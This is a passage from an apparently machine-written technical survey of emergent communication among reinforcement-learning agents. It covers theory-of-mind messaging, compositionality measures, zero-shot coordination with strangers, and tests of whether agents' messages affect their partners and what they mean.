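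Their agents choose among targets, such as landmarks to occupy or moving objects for a camera to follow. Every agent knows where the others are and which way they face. From this, agent $i$ estimates which targets agent $j$ can see, and then the probability $g^*_{i,j,q}$ that $j$ will choose target $q$. Training compares the guesses with $j$'s real choices, where $g_{j,q}$ is 1 if $j$ chose target $q$ and 0 if not:

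$$L = -\sum_{j \ne i} \sum_q \big[g_{j,q} \log g^*_{i,j,q} + (1 - g_{j,q}) \log(1 - g^*_{i,j,q})\big]$$

If $i$ assigns a probability of 0.8 to a target that $j$ chose and 0.3 to one that $j$ did not choose, the loss is $0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58$. A second loss of the same form measures the error in $i$'s guesses about what $j$ can see.

The message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is unusual because it contains $i$'s prediction of $j$'s own goals, in effect "I expect you to take the second target". The receiver adds up these predictions from all its teammates, takes into account which targets it expects others to cover, and then chooses for itself. The message is short and the designer gives it a definite meaning, although the numbers in it come from training.

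An agent uses these guesses to decide whom to contact, whereas the programs of Inala and colleagues used distance and angle. The agents at first contacted almost everyone, so during training Wang and colleagues also compare the receiver's choice with and without the messages it receives. If the difference is below a threshold, the senders learn to drop those links.

With four cameras and five moving targets, ToM2C scored 75, compared with 71 for a method that broadcasts to everyone and about 66 for three other methods, including one without communication. A search with access to the whole scene scored 80. In a task where seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks, ToM2C scored −0.79, slightly worse than a method with a central coordinator (−0.61) and much better than the rest (−1.59 or lower). The comparison with the rest is partly unfair, because only ToM2C and the coordinator method used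 a separate, shared policy for moving to the chosen landmark.

Removing the messages hurt the camera team less than removing the model of other agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model contributes most, though removing it also disrupts the choice of whom to contact. To learn to model others, the agents need their teammates' true views and goals during training. Afterwards they still need everyone's position and direction, which the hunters in the small hunt don't have.

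Agents with good models of their teammates might sometimes manage without messages. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) give each agent separate representations of its own beliefs and goals and those of others. The agent plans by reasoning about how the others will plan. They tested this on collision avoidance and foraging, with no communication channel. *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), has agents infer their teammates' goals in a task where everyone sees the full state. That setting suits the approach because only the other agents' goals are unknown. In the hunt, B could watch A walk north-east and guess that there is prey, but only if B could see A.

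### Messages about the speaker

Plans, goals and influence all concern the agents rather than the prey. But Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, claim that researchers in emergent communication have studied what agents communicate while barely asking whether agents develop signals for referring to themselves.

They call a token $m_i$ from agent $i$ *indexical* if it meets three conditions:

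$$I(m_i; s_i) \gg I(m_i; s_j), \qquad I(m_i; c_i \mid s_i) \approx 0, \qquad R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}} \gg 0$$

The token must carry much more information about the sender's private state $s_i$ than about anyone else's. Given that state, the token must carry almost no further information about the sender's circumstances $c_i$. The team must do much better with messages than without.

In Wu and Xiao's experiment, each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six tokens or stay silent. With messages, agents got the action for the partner's state right 91% of the time, compared with 33% without, which is chance. The tokens met the definition in all ten runs, but an agent's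 own state is the only useful thing to send in this task. Wu and Xiao say they expected this result.

They also added an *echo*, which returns an agent's last message to it. During training, they replaced a quarter of the echoes with random tokens. Speaking carries a small penalty, so an agent has a reason to stay silent once its partner knows its state. Wu and Xiao then changed one token in an agent's echo and measured how much more likely the agent became to speak at the next step.

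| What the agent received back | Runs | Increase when its own token changed | Increase when its partner's token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last message | 10 | 23.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Nothing during training | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Its own message from another episode | 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | 5 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

The third row shows that agents don't respond to just any odd token on an extra input. The fourth shows that they can learn which of two unlabelled messages is their own. After a mismatch at the third step, the new message also raised the partner's accuracy by 7.9 points compared with a token from another episode, and the effect was positive in all ten runs. By the next step, the gain had fallen to 1.1 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the agents rarely sent a message.

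In a variant where an agent's state sometimes changed partway through, the sender sent a message after the change that usually matched the new state, so it was not just repeating what it had planned to send before. At the ordinary rate of corruption, however, only three of the ten pairs often sent new messages.

This is good evidence that agents can learn to monitor and correct their own messages, but it is not evidence of a token that refers to the speaker, because the receiver always knows who sent a message or can work it out by elimination. The definition is also loose enough to cover a lot of earlier work. A hunter that reports its own position meets the first condition, and so would a car that announces its plan. In 2018, Jaques and colleagues were already measuring how consistently speakers' symbols matched their own actions. The claim of neglect is therefore fair for words like "I",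 but not for messages about oneself.

The English word "I" follows the same rule for every speaker, but a pair in which A and B use different tokens for the same state would still meet the definition. Agents need a word like "I" only when a message could be about someone else. If A can report either its own state or B's, listeners who know that A is speaking still need to know whose state it means. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had a similar need because their goals could be tasks for another agent. They met it with a separate symbol for each agent, which is a name rather than a pronoun.

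## Whether structured codes carry over to new situations and new partners

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents could state an unfamiliar goal by combining familiar symbols. In a *compositional code* like this, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. In the hunt, A could use 7 words for columns and 7 for rows, and identify any of the 49 cells with one of each. B would then understand a report of prey even in a cell where the hunters had never found any. If A had a separate symbol for every cell, B could not interpret one that had never come up in training.

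The usual argument that agents need composition to generalise looks stronger as worlds get bigger, since two attributes with 100 values each make 10,000 objects but need only 200 words. The experiments support the argument less than one might expect, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure composition.

### Scoring a code for structure

The standard measure is *topographic similarity*, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, count the attributes in which they differ. Then count the fewest symbols one has to add, remove or replace to turn one message into the other. Rank all the pairs by each count. If pair $p$ has ranks $u_p$ and $v_p$, topographic similarity is the correlation

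$$\rho = \frac{\sum_p (u_p-\bar u)(v_p-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (u_p-\bar u)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_p (v_p-\bar v)^2}}$$

where bars mark averages and tied pairs share a rank. The maximum is 1.

Suppose two pairs of agents describe the same four objects with the letters a and b.

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular code | aa | ab | ba | bb |
| Swapped code | aa | ab | bb | ba |

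In the regular code, two messages differ in as many letters as their objects differ in attributes, so the score is 1. The swapped code exchanges the two words for blue shapes, so the messages for a red circle and a blue circle have no letters in common (aa and bb), while those for a red circle and a blue square differ by one letter. Over the six pairs of objects, the numbers of differing attributes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and the numbers of differing letters are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, which gives a score of −0.5. Both codes still identify every object, so both earn full reward.

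The swapped code does have a pattern, because its first letter gives the colour and its two letters match only for circles. Topographic similarity misses this. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, therefore added two measures. *Positional disentanglement* checks whether each position in a message is about one attribute only:

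$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the message length and $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$. That symbol carries the most information about attribute $a_1^j$ and the second most about $a_2^j$. *Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* uses the same formula but replaces positions with symbol counts, so it ignores order.

| Measure | Regular code | Swapped code |
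|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |

The swapped code even scores higher on the last measure, which ignores order and so treats "ab" and "ba" as the same. The measures disagree in similar ways on real codes. Across all the successful codes in the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was just 0.08.

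### Restricting agents until they compose

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) describe how much they had to restrict two agents before a compositional code appeared. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner has to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. They talk for two rounds, each sending one symbol per round. Both receive a reward of 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and −10 otherwise. Under every set of restrictions, the agents learned to answer almost perfectly for the four fifths of the objects they trained on.

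When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. New objects had no such pair, and the questioner got both of their attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

The experimenters then allowed 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one word per attribute and one per value. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to convey the whole task, and the answerer used its two symbols together to label a combination of values. Twelve symbols over two rounds allow 144 labels, and each task has only 16 possible answers, so the agents did not need to give any symbol a fixed meaning.

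The code became compositional when the answerer had only four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. Without memory, it could not tell which round it was in, so it had to answer the same question the same way each time. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 78 questions (six tasks for each of 13 objects), so they are only rough estimates. The restrictions changed the agents as well as the code, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from composition.

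### Generalising without composition

Chaabouni and colleagues doubted that such restrictions were necessary for generalisation, because 64 objects is very few. They gave their speakers objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. The listener had to name every attribute, and a tenth of the combinations never appeared in training. As the number of possible objects grew, accuracy on new ones approached 100%. This also happened when the number of training examples stayed the same, so the variety of the examples mattered as well as their number.

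These codes were often not compositional by any of the three measures. The researchers tested for a link between compositionality and accuracy on new objects in 141 settings and found a significant one in only four. This is limited evidence against a link, because most settings had at most ten runs and a correlation would have had to be around 0.8 to count as significant. Stronger evidence comes from one setting with many successful runs, where codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

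One of these codes shows how agents can manage this. It used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes. The listener could identify one attribute from the third symbol alone 89% of the time, and the other from the second symbol alone 68% of the time. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguity about either attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this to how people use context to understand words with several meanings.

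Codes that scored high on positional disentanglement still tended to generalise well. Of those that scored above 0.5, 90% let agents identify more than 80% of new objects. For topographic similarity the share was only 11%, although this figure also includes small worlds, where agents usually generalised poorly.

The experiments also count against the idea that limiting the number of possible messages produces structure. In the larger worlds, agents failed to learn even the training objects unless they had several times as many possible messages as objects (about six times on average), although a perfectly compositional code would need only one message per object. Kottur and colleagues' agents developed a compositional code only after losing nearly all their spare messages, but their world was small enough for them to learn with so few.

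### Describing categories instead of single objects

Agents might fail to combine symbols into structured messages because their task doesn't require it. If ten pictures show ten different kinds of object, the speaker only needs to name the kind. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, Zhang (2024) calculates the fewest attributes that distinguish a target from the other pictures, and argues that one or two symbols are enough in most games with real photographs. Zhang then built two artificial datasets, one requiring the speaker to mention at least two attributes and the other at least three. Allowing messages longer than two symbols raised accuracy by about 25 points on the first and about 50 on the second.

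In an ordinary *reference game*, the speaker describes one object. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) had the speaker describe a group of objects instead, such as ten different red triangles. In their *set reference game*, the listener has to pick out the same pictures from a larger collection. In their *concept game*, the listener sees different red triangles from the speaker, much as the listener in the earlier game with photographs saw a different dog.

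The experiments measured how closely messages matched categories using *adjusted mutual information*, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. They also tested agents on games the agents had not trained on. The figures are for artificial shapes, with five runs per game. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Training game | Accuracy on new categories | Match between messages and categories | Accuracy in reference game | Accuracy in concept game |
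|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 0.04 | 98% | 50% |
| Set reference | 87% | 0.59 | 91% | 90% |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 83% | 82% |

Accuracy on new categories fell as the codes became more systematic, but the games also became harder. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they test agents on the same kind of game. Agents from the concept game could still describe single objects fairly well. Agents from the reference game were at chance once the listener saw different pictures, even when those pictures showed shape and colour combinations from their own game. The same pattern appeared with photographs of birds, although the best match was only 0.26.

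Agents can have a consistent message for every category without building those messages from meaningful parts. To check for parts, Mu and Goodman trained a network to combine the agents' messages for two simple concepts into a message for the combined concept, then tested it on combinations it had not trained on. Listeners from the concept game got 70% of pictures right with the network's messages, compared with 84% using the speaker's own and 56% using the speaker's message for the most similar other concept. So the code had some compositional structure, but not always the kind a person would recognise. For example, the speaker's message for "green triangle" reused symbols from "green" but none from "triangle".

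### Showing the listener a different picture

Giving the two agents different pictures can also help them communicate relations between objects. In *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, Feng, An and Lu (2024) used images of two shapes in one of four spatial relations, such as one above the other. Five shapes give 100 combinations, and the agents trained on 80 of them. The speaker sent six symbols from a vocabulary of five, and in the test the listener had to find the matching image among 20.

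There were three kinds of training data:

- Each combination always had the same image.
- Images varied from round to round, but speaker and listener saw an identical target.
- A program drew separate images for the speaker and the listener, with shapes of different sizes, angles and positions.

Agents trained on separate images found the right one nearly 80% of the time for new combinations. The other agents could not generalise to separate images, although those with varied but identical targets did well on the kind of images they had trained on. Varied data was therefore not enough, and the task also had to be one that agents could not solve by comparing details.

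Feng and colleagues then trained a new listener to recognise combinations from each speaker's messages. It reached 90.8% accuracy with speakers that had trained on separate images and about 32% with the others. The code also helped in a task with several steps, where a listener had to arrange two objects on a 3 × 3 grid. The listener learned faster from the speaker's symbols than from the image features of pre-trained networks, and could not learn from raw pixels. However, the target images showed combinations from the speaker's training, so this experiment tests transfer to a new task but not to new combinations.

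In one experiment, both agents used a vision network that was meant to help them see better and already treated different images of the same combination as similar. They did well in training but poorly on new combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network removed the variation that had forced the agents to describe relations.

### Teaching a code to new learners

Composition may help a code survive even if agents can generalise without it. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the speakers from successful pairs and trained new listeners on their codes, and the listeners learned compositional codes faster. The correlation between positional disentanglement, a measure of composition, and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners built like the originals, 0.71 for much smaller ones and 0.35 for listeners with a different design. The speakers had developed these codes without any pressure to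 teach them, so composition may arise by chance and then spread. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about learning speed, using hand-crafted simulations.

In *iterated learning*, each generation of agents learns from a sample of the previous generation's messages and then teaches the next. A newcomer that hears the names of only three of the four coloured shapes can work out the fourth if the code is regular. Otherwise it has to invent a name, which the next generation then learns. Over time, names that learners can work out from other names tend to last. Computer simulations and studies of people have both found that codes become more compositional in this way. According to *CtD*, Li and Bowling in 2019 and Ren and colleagues in 2020 were among the first to try iterated learning with emergent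 communication, by resetting agents' networks between generations.

Kumar and Joseph (2025), in *Emergence of Recursive Language through Bootstrapping and Iterated Learning*, apply the idea to *recursion*, in which a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. A speaker guides a listener across a map of six coloured points. It describes a point in up to three words, one each for its distance band, direction and colour. If the target is two steps away, the speaker gives a phrase for the point in between and then a phrase for the target. Their grammar is

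$$S \to P\,S \mid \square, \qquad P \to C_1\, C_2\, C_3$$

where $S$ is a message, $P$ is a phrase, each $C$ is a word, and the square is a null word that ends the message. Because $S$ appears on both sides of the arrow, a message could in principle go on for any number of steps.

The first two agents learned to guide each other over one or two steps. Two agents that joined later started as listeners and ended up with almost the same vocabulary as the original pair. Fewer than 5% of trials failed.

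This experiment is good evidence that newcomers can learn a working code, but weak evidence that recursion emerged. The experimenters supplied the concepts, penalised poor word order and rewarded agents for using one null word throughout. Nothing was more than two steps away, and two phrases in a row could be a list just as easily as a recursive structure. The original agents had also already settled on a code and stayed in the population, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching created the code's structure.

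### Learning words before phrases

*Composition through Decomposition* (CtD) reports the highest scores for composition of any experiment here. Its agents use a codebook of prototypes like VQ-VIB's and train in two steps. In the first, all the targets in a round share exactly one concept. For example, the speaker might see a blue circle and a blue square, so the only useful message is "blue". In the second, the agents use the codebook to describe targets that share several concepts, such as blue triangles, with one word for each concept.

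The test used combinations that never appeared in training. The figures are accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

For three of the four kinds of data, agents that had learned only single words were much better at describing new combinations than agents that had trained on combinations from the start. The fourth kind, QR codes, contains the same kind of information as the lists of attributes, but its black and white patterns don't divide into parts that match the attributes. Learning single words first didn't help with the QR codes, and agents reached 0.98 with a code that scored close to zero on most measures of composition.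 This fits the earlier finding that agents can generalise without composition.

The choice of measure matters here too. With the lists of attributes, the code scored 0.98 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement but 0.05 for positional disentanglement, because the agents ignored word order.

When the speaker saw only one target per round in the first step, instead of several at once, the scores for composition fell almost to chance. But using several targets requires someone to first sort the training data so that the targets share exactly one concept, which means deciding what the concepts are. The researchers also matched the vocabulary size to the number of concepts, and the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to convey. This resembles how designers supply predicates in neuro-symbolic systems. Results were weaker for ordinary photographs, where it is less clear what the parts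 should be.

### Talking to strangers

A code that works for any new object can still fail with a new partner. With the letters a and b, eight codes for the four coloured shapes score 1 for topographic similarity, since either position can give the colour and the two letters in each position can swap meanings. Suppose a speaker and a listener independently learned one of these codes, each equally likely. They have a one in eight chance of using the same code and a two in eight chance of agreeing on two of the four objects. Otherwise they agree on none. On average the listener identifies one object in four, which is no better than guessing.

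Composition helps agents that are new to each other once they have had some contact. A listener that knows the code is regular can work out the whole code after learning that "aa" is a red circle and "ab" is a red square. With an arbitrary code, it would need a third example. The new listeners in the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues had such contact because they trained on the speaker's messages. *Zero-shot teaming*, in which agents have to work with a stranger immediately, is much harder.

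Making messages take energy to send can remove some of the arbitrariness. Most experiments use *cheap talk*, messages that are free to send, so every relabelling of a code earns the same reward. Suppose instead that three signals take 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, and that agents need to express three intentions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Giving the lowest-energy signal to the most common intention, the next lowest to the second most common, and the highest to the rarest uses $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ units on average. The other five codes use between 1.7 and 2.5. Two agents that have never met can both arrive at the lowest-energy code if they know how much energy each signal takes and how often each intention occurs.

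In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard, Meier and colleagues tested whether simulated agents that signal by moving their joints could communicate with new partners. When some meanings came up more often than others, and all agents knew these frequencies and how much energy each movement took, they could find codes that worked with new partners. These codes were hard to find in practice, and the researchers had to add training aids such as a graded series of tasks.

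*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) also relies on costly messages and unequal frequencies. Its agents learn which changes to a code make no difference to the game, so they can avoid conventions that a stranger would have no reason to share. Earlier methods for coordinating with strangers needed the designer to list these symmetries in advance.

If the prey is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, the hunters can't use signal costs to work out which signal goes with which corner. All 24 ways of assigning four signals to the corners have the same average cost, even if some signals cost more than others, so the hunters would need some other clue.

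A drawing can convey meaning by looking like the thing it stands for. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), separately trained groups of sketching agents understood each other better when the groups were larger. A larger group may discourage private habits, much as a third partner led Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' foragers to speak alike. A large group using symbols, however, could agree on a code that still differs from every other group's. LAMARL's mixed teams avoided this problem by sharing an oracle.

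## What messages reveal about a learned policy

A person watching a team of agents does not know their communication code. Besides whether the team succeeds, the observer may want to know why a hunter went north and what it would do if the prey ran. Messages may help answer these questions because they are short and the agents produce them while acting, though a message can pass some of the tests below and fail others.

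| Question | How to test it | A message that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Ask people what it means, or have them act on it | A list of real numbers with no key |
| Does it carry information? | Check whether it varies with what the sender observes or does | The same symbol at every step |
| Does it affect the receiver? | Change it, keep everything else fixed, and compare the receiver's actions | An accurate report that the receiver ignores |
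| Is it faithful to what drives behaviour? | Change the situation and the message separately, and compare the effects with the apparent meaning | "Prey north", if the hunters use it as an order to attack |

In the last example, suppose A sends "prey north" only when both hunters are ready, and B attacks whenever it receives that message. The message is readable to a person, carries information, and changes what B does. But someone who takes it as a report of the prey's position would wrongly expect B to walk north.

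Published tests often cover only one row of the table. For example, GLC's BLEU scores give evidence about whether a person could read the messages. Researchers also typed messages to LAMARL agents, which tested whether words affect the receiver.

### Signalling, listening and causal influence

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave formal definitions of positive signalling and positive listening. Let $\bar m$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ be the messages, observations and actions of one agent over an episode. The agent shows positive signalling if

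$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a$$

where $\not\perp$ means that two things are statistically dependent. An agent with policy $\pi$ shows positive listening if some message $m$ from another agent satisfies

$$\big\| \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \big\|_\tau > 0$$

Here $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message, and the distance compares the agent's expected paths. Almost any agent with a channel meets both definitions to some degree, so researchers measure how strongly it meets them. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds finer definitions.

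A common measure of signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m) \log_2 \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). The experimenter fixes what the receiver observes, tries every message, and records how the receiver's action probabilities change:

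$$CIC = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\sum_{m} p(m) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid o, m) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\, \pi(a \mid o, m')}\right]$$

Jaques and colleagues' influence reward has the same form, but they used it to train agents rather than to examine them.

Suppose A goes north or south with equal probability, sending $x$ before it goes north and $y$ before it goes south. Each combination occurs half of the time, so A's speaker consistency is

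$$2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

B goes north with probability 0.6 whichever symbol it receives. Every logarithm in the CIC is then $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the CIC is 0. An observer could predict all of A's moves from its messages, yet swapping $x$ for $y$ would not affect the hunt. If A sent both symbols equally often and B followed them perfectly, the CIC would be 1 bit.

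The CIC holds the receiver's observation fixed because averaging over observations can hide whether the receiver uses the messages. In the game with three bits, agent 2 sees $s_2$ and must choose the bit that makes the total even. If agent 1 reports $s_1$ truthfully, agent 2 should copy the message when $s_2 = 0$ and choose the opposite bit when $s_2 = 1$. Over many rounds, each message comes before each action equally often. *Instantaneous coordination*, an earlier measure that averages over rounds, is therefore 0, while the CIC is 1 bit.

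The result also depends on the weights $p(m)$, which Lowe and colleagues' algorithm sets to the probability that the sender would send each message in that situation. In Lewis's game, a sender with a working code sends only one signal in each state, so the formula compares that signal with itself and gives 0, even if the receiver obeys it every time. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this.

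The basic CIC also measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next move. If B has to walk around a wall before turning towards the prey, A's message can change B's route without changing its next move. In a long task, the one-step CIC could therefore be 0 for an agent that listens, although Lazaridou and Baroni describe a high CIC as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling some messages and following the receivers' behaviour for longer.

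### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues found positive signalling without positive listening in trained agents. In each round of their game, two agents whose interests only partly overlap see both agents' rewards for every combination of actions, exchange messages, then act simultaneously. The agents didn't learn to signal when the rewards stayed the same from round to round, but when the rewards were randomized each round, each agent's messages came to predict its own actions.

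The researchers then trained agents whose partners received random symbols instead of the real messages. The real messages could no longer affect anyone, but they predicted the sender's actions just as well as when they were delivered. The figures below give speaker consistency in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
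| Partner receives random symbols | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The link between messages and actions came from the design of the network. The action and message outputs shared every layer but the last, and choosing an action required the shared layers to sort situations by the action they called for. Even a message output with random weights therefore tends to produce different symbols for different actions. When messages had their own network, the link almost disappeared.

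The CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the games with two actions and in nearly all the larger games. The reported values need careful reading because that minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, such as 1.386 for four messages, rather than 0. This suggests that the calculation included an extra constant. The average for two actions was 1.408, so messages contributed only about 0.02 nats.

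Both agents could see all the rewards, so they had little reason to listen, and a separate network could predict an agent's action about as well without that agent's message as with it. In the hunt, B can't see the prey, so A's report isn't redundant in this way. The experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows that a match between messages and actions isn't enough to establish communication, though they don't claim that the failure is common.

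Deleting messages after training can be a misleading test for communication. A network may fail when it receives blank messages it never saw in training, even if the original messages were useless. It is safer to train another team without a communication channel, or to swap one familiar message for another.

Newer experiments do change the messages. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) replaced a discrete symbol while keeping the receiver's state fixed. In a task designed for the test, this changed the probability of the receiver's action by an average of 0.998, nearly the largest change possible. According to the paper, this result doesn't make the symbols interpretable to people. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the same measures to language models that exchange vectors instead of text.

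A recording of agents at work is weaker evidence, though the set-up can strengthen it. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a hunt on a 10 × 10 grid in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message. At the next step, a teammate that cannot see turns round and heads for the prey. The teammate might have turned by chance, but it could not have been reacting to something it saw, and the team also earned more reward with communication.

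### Success without concepts

A message that affects the receiver may not mean what it seems to mean. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained agents on the game in which one agent uses a single symbol to tell the other which of two photographs, such as a cat and a car, is the target. Both agents saw the pair, and they succeeded almost every time. The researchers sorted 463 kinds of object into 20 broad categories and found a symbol purity of 46%, compared with 19% by chance. They concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general properties of objects.

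Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game and looked inside the agents' networks. Each agent received a photograph as a list of numbers from an image-recognition network and converted it into a list of its own. The researchers calculated how similar every two photographs were in each agent's lists and in the originals. The two agents' similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the originals. Between the original lists and the sender's, the similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

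If the agents were learning categories, their representations of photographs of the same kind of object should have become more alike, but on average they became less alike. The researchers then replaced the numbers representing the photographs with random noise and tested the agents without further training, on a task where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Training | Both see the same photographs | Different photographs of the same objects | Noise |
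|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects such as cats or cars, so the agents must have been able to succeed by comparing details. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the other noise vector, the sender's preferred symbol changed for over 99% of pairs. They take this as a sign that symbols describe a contrast between two inputs rather than a property of the target. But any successful sender has to change its symbol when the target changes, whatever the symbols mean, because the receiver sees the same pair either way.

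An earlier result supports their interpretation better. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' senders used only two symbols, which the researchers interpreted as roughly separating living from non-living things. If each object always got the same symbol, the two objects would share a symbol in at least about half of the pairs. The receiver would have to guess on those pairs, so it could succeed at most about 75% of the time overall. It succeeded 99% of the time, so the symbol must have depended on the other photograph as well as the target.

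The noise test shows that neither success nor above-chance purity is enough to conclude that a symbol means "cat". Concepts may still have played a part when the agents saw photographs. To reach 83% accuracy on different photographs, the agents must have used something that two pictures of the same kind of object share, though this could be a colour or texture.

### Extracting rules from messages

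A program can search agents' messages for patterns, so researchers don't have to guess what a symbol means from a few examples. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) introduced one that needs only the messages and a list of properties for each picture.

For example, if we add the letter z to the front of every message in the swapped code for coloured shapes, the agents send "zaa" for a red circle, "zab" for a red square, "zbb" for a blue circle and "zba" for a blue square.

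1. The program groups the messages by the value of one property. For colour, the red group contains "zaa" and "zab", and the blue group contains "zbb" and "zba".
2. It finds the positions that stay constant within each group. The red messages all have z and then a, and the blue messages all have z and then b.
3. It looks for positions that vary together. The circles are "zaa" and "zbb", so no single letter after z marks a circle, but the pairs "aa" and "bb" do.
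4. It removes anything that is constant in every group. The z goes, which leaves the rule that a in the second position means red and b means blue.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied ASRD to ten speakers, each paired with ten listeners. One dataset contained drawings of two shapes, like those Feng and colleagues used. The other contained photographs of people, animals and round objects, with 96 labelled attributes such as colours and activities. They passed the drawings to the agents in three ways, and for each way ASRD found the same number of rules for all ten speakers.

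| Pictures | Listener's accuracy | Rules per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings, image features averaged | 23.5% | 6 |
| Drawings, all features kept | 36.0% | 8 |
| Drawings, all features kept, special starting weights | 27.4% | 10 |
| Photographs, same three methods | 94–95% | 12–25 |

For the first row, the program found that seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The first of the other three was 12 when both shapes were empty circles. The first two were 12 and 10 when the shapes were empty squares or crosses, and all three were 10 when the shapes were filled and different from each other. No rule indicated whether one shape was above or beside the other, which makes sense because averaging an image's features removes much of the information about position.

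These rules are better for predicting the message from the picture than for working out the picture from the message. The pattern for two filled circles has 10 in the last two positions, and the message 10-10-10 also fits that pattern. A reader who sees 10-10-10 may not be able to tell whether the filled shapes are the same.

A person also has to supply the list of properties. The experimenters' list included "both shapes filled", and without it the rule for 10-10-10 would have had no simple description. If the speaker had used a symbol for the distance between the shapes, the program could not have named that property. The program also worked less well on the photographs, where a whole string of symbols could stand for a single value such as "skateboarding". The rules for these messages mostly list what whole strings mean rather than how symbols combine.

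More rules don't necessarily mean better communication, since listeners did best with the drawings when the program found eight rules, not ten. A useful next test would be to predict messages for pictures the program hadn't used. Even accurate predictions would establish only positive signalling, because ASRD never changes a message to see how the listener responds. Zhang's classifier has the same limitation. It identified the sender's situation from a learned symbol 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but this doesn't show that the partner used the information.

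### Clustering plots as evidence

Researchers often plot messages or a network's internal values to argue that agents have learned meaningful categories. Each point may have hundreds of numbers, so they first reduce these to two or three. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most, while t-SNE is designed to keep similar points close together. Researchers then colour the points by a property such as the agent's next action.

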